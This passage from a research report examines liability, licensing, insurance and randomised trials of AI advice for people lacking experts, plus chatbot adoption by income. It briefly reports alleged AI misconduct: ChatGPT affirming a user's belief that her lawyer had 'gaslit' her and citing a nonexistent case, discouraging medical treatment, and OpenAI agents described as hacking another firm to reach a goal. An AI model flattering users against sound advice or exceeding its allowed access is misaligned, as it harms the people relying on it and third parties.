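Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The damages were $20 too low because he put the cost of the two tickets at $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36 and overstated by $10 what one of the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate.

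Courts do not have to follow the *Moffatt* decision, but Business Law Today calls it a "helpful reminder" that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that followed fixed programs. The decision's reasoning fits any business that offers its customers a chatbot, such as a bank or a translation agency.

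The reasoning is much harder to apply to someone who consults ChatGPT or Claude on their own:

| What Moffatt had to prove | Air Canada's chatbot | A general-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Airline and paying customer | Unsettled for advice on any subject, often to people who pay nothing |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The airline's own page contradicted it | Often easy to show if the user saved the chat |
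| The company was careless | It failed to make its chatbot match its own policy | The user must show what reasonable care means for a system that takes any question |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Nothing marked one part of the website as less reliable | The user agreed to check the answer |
| The customer lost money | The difference in fare | The same, but the terms cap what the user can recover |

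If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT the same question and got the same wrong answer, Air Canada would have had a good defence, because the airline would not have made the statement. OpenAI could have pointed to its terms of use.

### Suits against AI developers

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America brought one of the first suits to accuse an AI developer of practising law without a licence. The insurer was the opponent of a ChatGPT user, not a user itself.

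Nippon Life (2026) alleges in its complaint that Graciela Dela Torre, who had disability insurance through her employer, settled a dispute over her benefits in January 2024. She gave up all further claims in return for a payment, and the court permanently dismissed the case. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he reminded her that she had given up those claims.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives Nippon Life's account of what happened next. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, at least one of which cited a case that did not exist.

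Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, accusing it of interfering with a settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The company argued that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself, and that users agree not to treat the output as professional advice. In the same filing, OpenAI called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice".

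Kalish thinks OpenAI is making two incompatible claims. They are easier to reconcile than this suggests, since a legal textbook also helps people who represent themselves without practising law. But a textbook doesn't read someone's letters from their lawyer and tell them that the lawyer has misled them.

Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, which is responsible for its product whether or not the product can intend anything. It has also cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another firm. In that account, OpenAI described the agents as going to "extreme lengths" to reach a goal.

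The judge could decide the case without settling the main question. An Illinois law from the 1800s bars unlicensed people from practising law, and a 1917 law bars corporations from doing so. Nippon Life relied on the older law, though Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

If the allegations are true, Dela Torre got the right answer from the licensed lawyer but preferred a wrong one. A ruling against OpenAI would compensate the insurer but not help her, and it might lead AI companies to refuse legal questions from people who have no lawyer.

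A user's lawsuit is a closer test of what users can recover. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 22 July. Winters says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT often gave spiritual guidance along with the medical advice. He accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

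Winters has to overcome OpenAI's terms, which Nippon Life never signed. They send most disputes to a private arbitrator, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account or goes to small claims court. They also contain the liability cap and the warnings. Similar warnings helped OpenAI in May 2025, when a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because OpenAI had told users that the output could be wrong.

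California law, which governs the terms, gives Winters a possible reply. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's supreme court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had given up the right to sue for negligence, because patients need the service and cannot bargain over the terms. A court would have to decide whether someone who types symptoms into a chatbot is in a similar position. The comparison is far from perfect, since Winters could have gone to a doctor at any time, whereas the hospital had taken charge of its patient's body.

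### Licensing the machine

Legislators have mostly tried to stop chatbots from posing as professionals. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the care. In March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

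A ban on chatbots posing as human professionals does not stop a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI from recommending a dose. Illinois went further in 2025 by prohibiting AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. The law protects people from bad AI therapy, but it also takes an option away from those who can't afford a therapist.

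According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a Utah pilot that began on 5 October lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah was already letting another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

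The stages give the state limited evidence before it relaxes control. If doctors find no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one, about 0.6%. This is probably good enough for a cream that might irritate the skin, but it would be a poor basis for letting an AI prescribe blood thinners. Some acne creams are also unsuitable in pregnancy, and a doctor who reviews only the patient's answers cannot spot a pregnancy the patient did not mention.

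In the first stage, a doctor still makes the final decision. By the third, no doctor has looked at most of the prescriptions, and an injured patient would probably have to make a claim against the company. California treats robotaxi companies similarly. Nobody has issued a permit like the robotaxi companies' for ChatGPT, which answers questions about acne, blood thinners and leases in the same chat window.

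### What insurers will cover

Insurers have reason to worry about AI even if it makes fewer mistakes than people, because they can spread the risk of many unrelated mistakes but struggle to cover one mistake that affects many clients at once. If 10,000 translators each have a 1% chance of a serious error in a year, about 100 of them will make one, and the number will not vary much. If their clients all use one AI model instead, and an update makes it drop the word "not" from certain clauses, thousands of clients could have a claim in the same week.

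Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and damage, and not to professional cover such as a solicitor's. Translators who post-edit machine output should still check whether their policy covers the machine's errors.

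Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays businesses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, had obtained malpractice insurance for the AI itself.

Such policies could eventually give clients something close to the protection of a solicitor's insurance. An insurer that has to pay for mistakes will want to know how often they happen, and buyers could use its premium to judge a chatbot's reliability, which they cannot do from its fluent answers. So far, though, the buyers are businesses that sell or use AI, so a shopkeeper who asks a free chatbot about a lease has no policy to claim on.

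### Whether clients pay for accountability

One possible reason people still hire experts is that they want somebody to hold responsible. If so, AI will replace few experts until AI companies accept that responsibility, however good their models become.

The argument that paid experts answer for their mistakes is weaker for studio engineers, who work without a licence and seldom face a claim large enough to justify a lawyer. An unhappy band can usually get a revised mix, but automated mastering also offers revisions at almost no cost. Most freelance translators and writers likewise offer clients little protection beyond a contract and their reputation.

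Even where the full set of protections exists, clients seldom use it. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had made one. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims. Most patients who claimed for a real error were paid, but they waited an average of five years after the injury, and for every dollar they received, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other costs.

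Both studies are old and American, and medicine is unlike translation. But a client who loses £3,000 because of a bad translation has even less reason to sue than an injured patient, because the legal costs could exceed the award.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, found that in most studies a greater risk of being sued was not associated with better care. This is discouraging for defenders of professional liability, who argue, plausibly, that the threat of a claim makes experts careful and so helps even clients who never sue. The threat of losing a licence may work better, but the review did not test it.

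In the invented contract example, the translator's full cost was 120 because insurance repaid 80% of any loss. If the client could never recover anything, the cost would rise to 200, still far below the chatbot's 502. The client benefits mainly from the translator's lower rate of serious errors, 1% against 5%, and less from the right to compensation.

Accountability is worth more to clients who have to answer to someone else. A hospital manager who books a qualified interpreter has complied with the law even if the interpreter makes a mistake, and an applicant who submits a sworn translation has met the ministry's requirement. A company that relies on its solicitor's opinion can show its shareholders that it took proper care. These clients would keep hiring people for some time after AI became more accurate, because the law, an official or a board requires a named person. Accountability matters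 less to a band choosing someone to mix its album, because the band only has to satisfy itself and its listeners.

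## Trials of AI advice for people with little access to experts

Several groups of researchers have run randomised trials to test whether people who follow AI advice end up better off. This question matters most for people who would otherwise have had no adviser. Studies of translators and freelancers cannot answer it, because they measure how good AI's work is and how much work people lose to it. In the trials, researchers choose at random who gets the AI, so if one group later does much better than the other, the AI is the likely cause. A fair trial compares AI with what people would otherwise have done, such as searching the internet, not with a consultant or specialist they could never have hired.

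### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Few small businesses in Kenya can afford a consultant. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave 322 Kenyan business owners an AI adviser and sent another 318 links to free training guides from the International Labour Organization. They recruited the owners in 2023 through an advertisement on Meta's platforms that did not mention AI, to avoid attracting AI enthusiasts. Nearly half of the owners sold food or clothes, and about a fifth were farmers. The owners' average profit was 19,550 shillings a month, or roughly $140.

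The owners were not typical of the poor. Their average age was 26, and just over half had completed college. According to the study's appendix, 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week, but *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, contradicts this by reporting that 80% had never used generative AI. If the appendix is correct, many owners in the comparison group had a chatbot of their own, which would make the adviser's effect look smaller.

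The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, and owners used it through WhatsApp. It was instructed to ask about the business, offer three to five cheap and practical strategies, and explain more about any strategy whose number the owner typed. The researchers warned owners that it could be wrong and showed them how to ask good questions. For example, a sugarcane farmer should mention the two-acre plot and the drought instead of just asking how to make more money. Nearly nine in ten owners with access asked it something.

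Over about two and a half months, the adviser made no statistically significant difference to sales and profits on average. But businesses that started in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse than similar businesses without the adviser, and those in the stronger half did over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is firmer. If the adviser had no effect, chance would produce a loss that large less than 1% of the time and a gain that large about 7% of the time.

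The weaker businesses did worse than the comparison group, but their profits did not necessarily fall. Average monthly profit rose to about 26,000 shillings both with and without the adviser, so some of them may have grown more slowly. The owners reported their own figures. The last survey was in early November 2023, so the trial cannot show whether owners of weaker businesses later learned to ignore bad suggestions.

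### Same advice, different choices

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar answers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, attributes the difference in their results to which advice they followed. Everyone received generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, along with ideas suited to their business. Stronger owners picked out the specific ideas. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers. A poultry farmer bought the chicks the adviser recommended and reported selling chicks for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150.

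Weaker owners were more likely to take the generic advice. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 41% reported discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Discounts can be costly for a small shop. If it buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount halves the profit on each sale, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same.

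This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Without the adviser, 55% of the stronger owners reported discounts or advertising, so the adviser only brought the weaker owners up to about the same level. Discounts are therefore not a mistake in themselves, and the harm must depend on whether they suit the business, which the trial did not measure. Otis and colleagues have also changed their explanation, having suggested in a February 2024 draft that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The difference in results between stronger and weaker owners is better supported than either explanation.

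David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the adviser costs only a few dollars per participant once it is built, and that there is some evidence that adding human coaches helps. He thinks the tool is "just a few tweaks away" from benefiting the great majority of users. That may be right, but adding coaches would bring back the expense that the adviser was supposed to save.

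### Self-diagnosis with a chatbot

The best-known trial of AI medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), tested whether chatbots help people decide what is wrong with them and where to go for care. It recruited 1,298 adults in Britain, who each read one or two of ten invented cases, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the right answers beforehand.

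Some participants used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models had come out that spring.

The researchers had also given each case directly to the models and saved every conversation, so they could trace where the right answer was lost. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

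| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model talks to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

In the control group, 47% of final answers included a relevant condition, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. People with a chatbot did worse than people without one, though the chatbot alone would have done far better than either group.

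The drop between the top two rows happened partly because participants left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only some of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing information. The models also misread some messages. Two participants described a sudden headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One reply correctly sent the participant to emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

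Participants then dropped roughly half of the remaining right answers between reading the chatbot's reply and making their decision. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

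Choosing what to do was harder even for the models. Given the whole case, they recommended the right action 56.3% of the time on average, while participants in all four groups chose it about 43% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Perfect communication between participants and models would therefore have raised the participants' scores but still left them wrong in more than four in ten cases.

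Acting out a written case is different from being ill. Real patients know their own symptoms and can answer follow-up questions that the script does not cover, which could make a chatbot more useful to them. But they have no written summary to copy from and may be frightened. The cases described common conditions, which people can often recognise or look up, so a chatbot might help more with rare ones.

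The researchers also tried a cheaper test, in which a second AI replaced the participants and played the patient. The second AI named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would greatly overestimate how much it helps people. Exam scores were also a poor guide to how well people did with a chatbot. Participants sometimes scored below 20% on a case even when the model they used had scored over 80% on exam questions about the same condition.

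### Advice to the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave AI advice to its staff instead of its patients. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year's internship, see most of Penda's patients without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer can open, and red for a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

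The design avoids some of the losses in the British trial because the officer does not have to think of a question, and the notes already contain the patient's temperature, heart rate and history. Vyonne Njeri, an officer at Penda, described one case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A four-month-old boy seemed to have a cold, but a yellow box prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whoosh and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

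*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This was about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so an independent test would be useful.

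Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that test as a randomised trial between April and July 2025, with 103 officers and about 9,700 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The tool still used GPT-4o, in a version from May 2025. Treatment counted as having failed if, for example, the patient's symptoms had not cleared up within 14 days. It failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

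After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. Most patients at a clinic like this get better anyway, so there are few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

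The tool did no obvious harm. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The savings may not cover the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Better notes or better care

A panel of doctors in the randomised trial also rated 2,000 sets of notes and judged that the officers with AI Consult wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans. A trial in Nigeria gives a reason to be cautious about treating these ratings as evidence that patients received better care.

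*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano in early 2025. The workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor on site examined the same patient separately and later rated both versions without knowing which had AI help. The doctor treated the patient, so no one received care based on the AI's advice.

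The workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Doctors from a university and a teaching hospital, who only read the notes, preferred the revised plans. The doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests supported their assessment. After the feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

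Notes can look thorough without being right about the patient, and someone reading them later cannot see what the health worker missed. This weakens Penda's evidence on diagnoses and treatment plans, which also comes from doctors reading notes. But it does not refute that evidence, because Penda's officers have more clinical training than the Nigerian health workers, and the developers spent months fitting Penda's tool to local guidelines and the officers' routine.

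### What better models would fix

The earliest of these trials used a model from 2023, and the larger medical ones used models from 2024 or an update of one. Today's models know more, but the older models in the British trial named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole case, so knowledge was not their main weakness. A newer model would help most by doing better at what the older ones did badly, such as asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities.

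Some evidence suggests that AI can often diagnose patients correctly when they describe their symptoms well. UNSW (2025) describes 384 trials in China in which simulated patients with unstable angina (a warning sign of a heart attack) or asthma consulted ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from Baidu. It diagnosed 77.3% of them correctly, more than human primary care providers did. But it ordered unnecessary tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate medicines in 57.8%. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, showed a similar pattern. These chatbots recommended too much care without earning a fee for it, although overtreatment is usually a worry with sellers who profit from it.

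Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a larger trial that could show whether newer models help ordinary people more. Between April and July 2025, 6,360 people took part, nearly five times as many as in the British trial. The researchers compared an AI chatbot with an ordinary internet search and with each person's own first guess.

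Fuller descriptions of the problem would have helped only a little in Nigeria. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The bigger difficulty was choosing among the model's suggestions. It made 3.75 per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that helped.

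If half of an assistant's suggestions help and half do equal harm, people who cannot tell them apart will gain nothing on average. People with good judgement can ignore the bad suggestions and use the good ones, which may be how the stronger Kenyan businesses gained from the same answers that hurt the weaker ones. A model that makes fewer bad suggestions would therefore most help the people who are worst at spotting them, even if its best ideas were no better.

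Training helps people use an AI's advice, but does not always stop them from relying on its mistakes. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. The British participants also had written cases and a capable model, but they had not spent years learning which symptoms matter. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed doctors answered questions about skin conditions with a model's help, without being told that some of its answers and citations were wrong. They became more accurate overall, but also relied on some of the wrong answers.

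Clinicians can also reject advice that they should have taken. In Penda's randomised trial, a panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28.4%. If the insurer Nippon Life is right, Graciela Dela Torre also rejected sound legal advice, believing ChatGPT over her own lawyer.

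Someone who recognises good advice must still be able to act on it. Njeri could examine the baby and refer him to a specialist, but a chatbot that gave his mother the same warning at home would have helped only if she could reach and pay for a clinic. The Kenyan business adviser had instructions to avoid costly suggestions, but renting out gaming accessories still requires money to buy them. Educate!, a non-profit, has been developing an AI coach for young entrepreneurs that records their daily sales and expenses, points out costs they have missed and can pass them to a human adviser. The coach should help them describe their business and choose what to do, but not find the money to do it.

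## Which income groups gain and which lose

People can have a free chatbot without using it often, or use it often without bringing it problems that would otherwise need an expert. Someone can ask for recipes every day and still pay a lawyer, or go without one. Most surveys measure only whether people have used AI, so they provide little evidence on whether poorer households now get help that richer ones used to buy.

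### Who uses AI in the United States

The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. The income limits below are for a household of three, adjusted for the local cost of living.

| Family income | Use chatbots | Have heard nothing about chatbots | Expect AI to be good for them personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (under $51,900) | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| Middle | 49% | 10% | 22% |
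| Upper (over $155,600) | 66% | 4% | 34% |

An older Census Bureau survey (2026) of about 30,000 households asked whether anyone at home had used AI in the previous two months. In June 2025, 40.2% of households with incomes under $25,000 said yes, compared with 76.7% of those with $150,000 or more, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). The share was 29.6% among people who had not finished high school and 74.9% among those with a bachelor's degree.

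Age explains part of the income gap, because only 23% of people over 65 use chatbots and many of them live on pensions. Price probably explains little of it, since the basic chatbots are free. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason they don't use chatbots, and fewer than a third said not knowing how was. But Pew did not offer cost as an answer, and people may lack interest because nobody has shown them what a chatbot could do for them.

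Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew had already put daily chatbot use at about 24% in February, so the level depends heavily on who runs the survey and how. Neither total shows whether frequent use has also grown among poorer people.

In the Census survey, 4.5% of adults, or about 12 million people, said their household had used AI instead of hiring a person. That is roughly one in 13 of the adults whose household used AI at all. The question doesn't count new uses, such as a tenant asking a chatbot about an eviction letter when they would never have called a lawyer.

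The benefit to households is harder to measure. About a third of workers who had used AI in the previous week told the Census Bureau that they had finished tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*). But an employee who finishes early may just get more work. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated from the answers that it was worth about $97 billion a year to Americans. That method tends to overstate the benefit to richer people, who ask for more because $50 matters less to them. Supporting Simo's claim that AI can give anyone the free time that wealthy people buy would require an estimate of hours saved at home at each income level, and nobody seems to have published a good one.

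### What a subscription buys

Few American households pay for AI. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites card data showing that about 2% of households pay, according to PNC Bank, and about 3% of Bank of America's customers do. Most subscribers pay $20 a month, and the average subscription lasts seven months. Nearly everyone else uses a free plan or one that an employer pays for.

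A $20-a-month plan costs $240 a year, which is about 1% of a $25,000 income and 0.16% of a $150,000 income. The monthly fee would be a seventh of the average monthly profit of the small businesses in the Kenyan trial. OpenAI also sells a cheaper plan, Go, which it launched in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, then less than $5.

Free plans have tighter limits. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. Companies change such limits often, but free plans have remained more restricted. The smaller model can be much worse at a specialist's task. In the test of damaged recordings, Google's lighter model identified the fault much less often than its stronger one.

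The limits on free use matter more for getting a task done than for getting advice. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that in work conversations with Claude, a typical explanation used about a fifth as much computing as the median conversation, measured by the amount of text the model processed and wrote. Building an app used more than three times the median. A free user can therefore easily ask what a lease clause means, but would soon run out of messages while building a booking system for a hair salon.

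Conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing as those about the worst-paid third. Anthropic classified conversations by task, not by the user's job, so a cleaner planning a marketing campaign would count as a marketing manager. Still, if people mostly ask about their own jobs, higher earners are getting more out of the same product.

### Use in richer and poorer countries

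By May 2025, ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that this pattern has continued, and that more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

The gap between two countries can widen even when the one with fewer users grows faster. If one country goes from 1 user per 100 people to 5 while another goes from 20 to 40, the first has grown much faster, but the difference between them has risen from 19 to 35. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) states that the gap in use per head is now closing, and names Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica as the countries that rose most in its rankings. A rise in rank is weak evidence that the gap is closing, because a country can overtake its neighbours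 without getting closer to the leaders.

Use of Claude varies widely between countries. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of that population and Canada's was 2.9 times, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Across countries, Anthropic found that 1% more income per head went with 0.7% more use. At that rate, a country ten times as rich per head would use Claude about five times as much.

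Anthropic's January 2026 report concluded that income per head still explained the differences in AI adoption between countries well. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the company's data and found that this did not hold for middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so its usage figures are a poor guide to how many people in Lagos ask a chatbot for medical advice.

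For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories, then sorted 202,590 conversations by purpose and subject. Personal matters accounted for 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Health and wellness was the largest single topic in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). Richer people often pay for help with health and translation.

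Not all of these conversations replaced a missing expert. One user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited participants through a website for paid online tasks, so the sample leaves out the poorest people in these countries, who are the least likely to have a doctor. Two thirds of the participants were men. The researchers did not check whether ChatGPT's answers were right.

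### What sellers in poorer countries lose

Many of the people who lose work to AI were never well paid. Freelancers who sell simple designs and articles online often live in much poorer countries than their clients do.

Online piecework could raise incomes in poor countries because clients in rich countries paid for it, while the freelancers' living costs were low. In late 2023 Bangladesh set the minimum wage for garment workers at 12,500 taka a month, then about $113. A designer selling $5 logos through Fiverr, which keeps 20% of the price, could earn the same from about 28 logos. The work required no visa or local employer, and students could do it between classes. But it required a computer, a good internet connection and usually some English, and there were far more freelancers than jobs, so few of the very poorest people benefited.

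*Using the Tool That Replaces You*, published in November 2026, describes interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Twenty-five were students, and 18 supported their families fully or in part. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and 16, including 13 of those users, said it was replacing freelance work. Eleven of the 16 thought replacement would mainly affect others, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or people in other fields.

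A student who had moved from graphic design to academic writing recalled an unwritten rule in his circle against designing a logo for less than $5. Logos now sell for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut everyone, and then template websites and AI. At $2 each, the designer in the example above would need to sell about 70 logos to earn the garment worker's wage. AI may make it possible to produce that many, but other designers have the same tools, and the designer would still have to find 70 clients.

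Clients can bargain down a freelancer's pay by saying they could use AI instead, whether or not the AI could do the job well. One freelancer in search engine optimisation and social media marketing said that clients offer her less and explain, "I can do this with AI, too."

Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and the researcher found participants through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews therefore show how freelancers can lose income, but not how many have. When prices fall, the client keeps the difference. If AI lets a restaurant in Ohio pay a designer in Dhaka less, someone in a rich country gains at the expense of someone in a poor one.

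### Whether AI narrows the gap

People who expect AI to reduce inequality argue that it helps most where expert help was missing. OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) makes this case for workers, citing a study of 5,179 customer support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14% on average and 34% among novices.

The same could happen among buyers. In an invented example, an expert charges $100 for help that a richer household would pay up to $300 for and a poorer one up to $60. Before a free chatbot becomes available, the richer household hires the expert and comes out $200 ahead, while the poorer one goes without.

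| Value of the chatbot's help, compared with the expert's | Richer household's gain from the chatbot | Poorer household's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0, because it keeps the expert | $30 |
| 80% | $40 | $48 |
| 100% | $100 | $60 |

A mediocre chatbot helps only the poorer household. Once the chatbot is more than about 83% as good as the expert, the richer household gains more in dollars because it no longer pays the fee. A $60 gain may still matter more to the poorer household than a $100 gain does to the richer one.

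The example assumes that bad advice does no harm and that both households use the chatbot equally well. But in the Kenyan trial, the adviser appeared to hurt the weaker businesses and help the stronger ones. The support agents are also a poor guide to how people at home would fare. Their employer chose the assistant and gave it one kind of task, while someone with a legal problem must work out what to ask and has no supervisor to notice a bad answer.

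### Whether educated people gain more

The opposite view is that people with more schooling and money will get more out of AI, as they do from libraries and the internet. The surveys suggest that these people do use AI more, and they may pass the habit on to their children. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, surveyed about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers and found that higher-income parents also encourage their teenagers to use AI more.

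The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results. If richer people started earlier, they have an advantage. But people who got poor results may have given up, which would make long-term users look more skilled even if nobody had improved.

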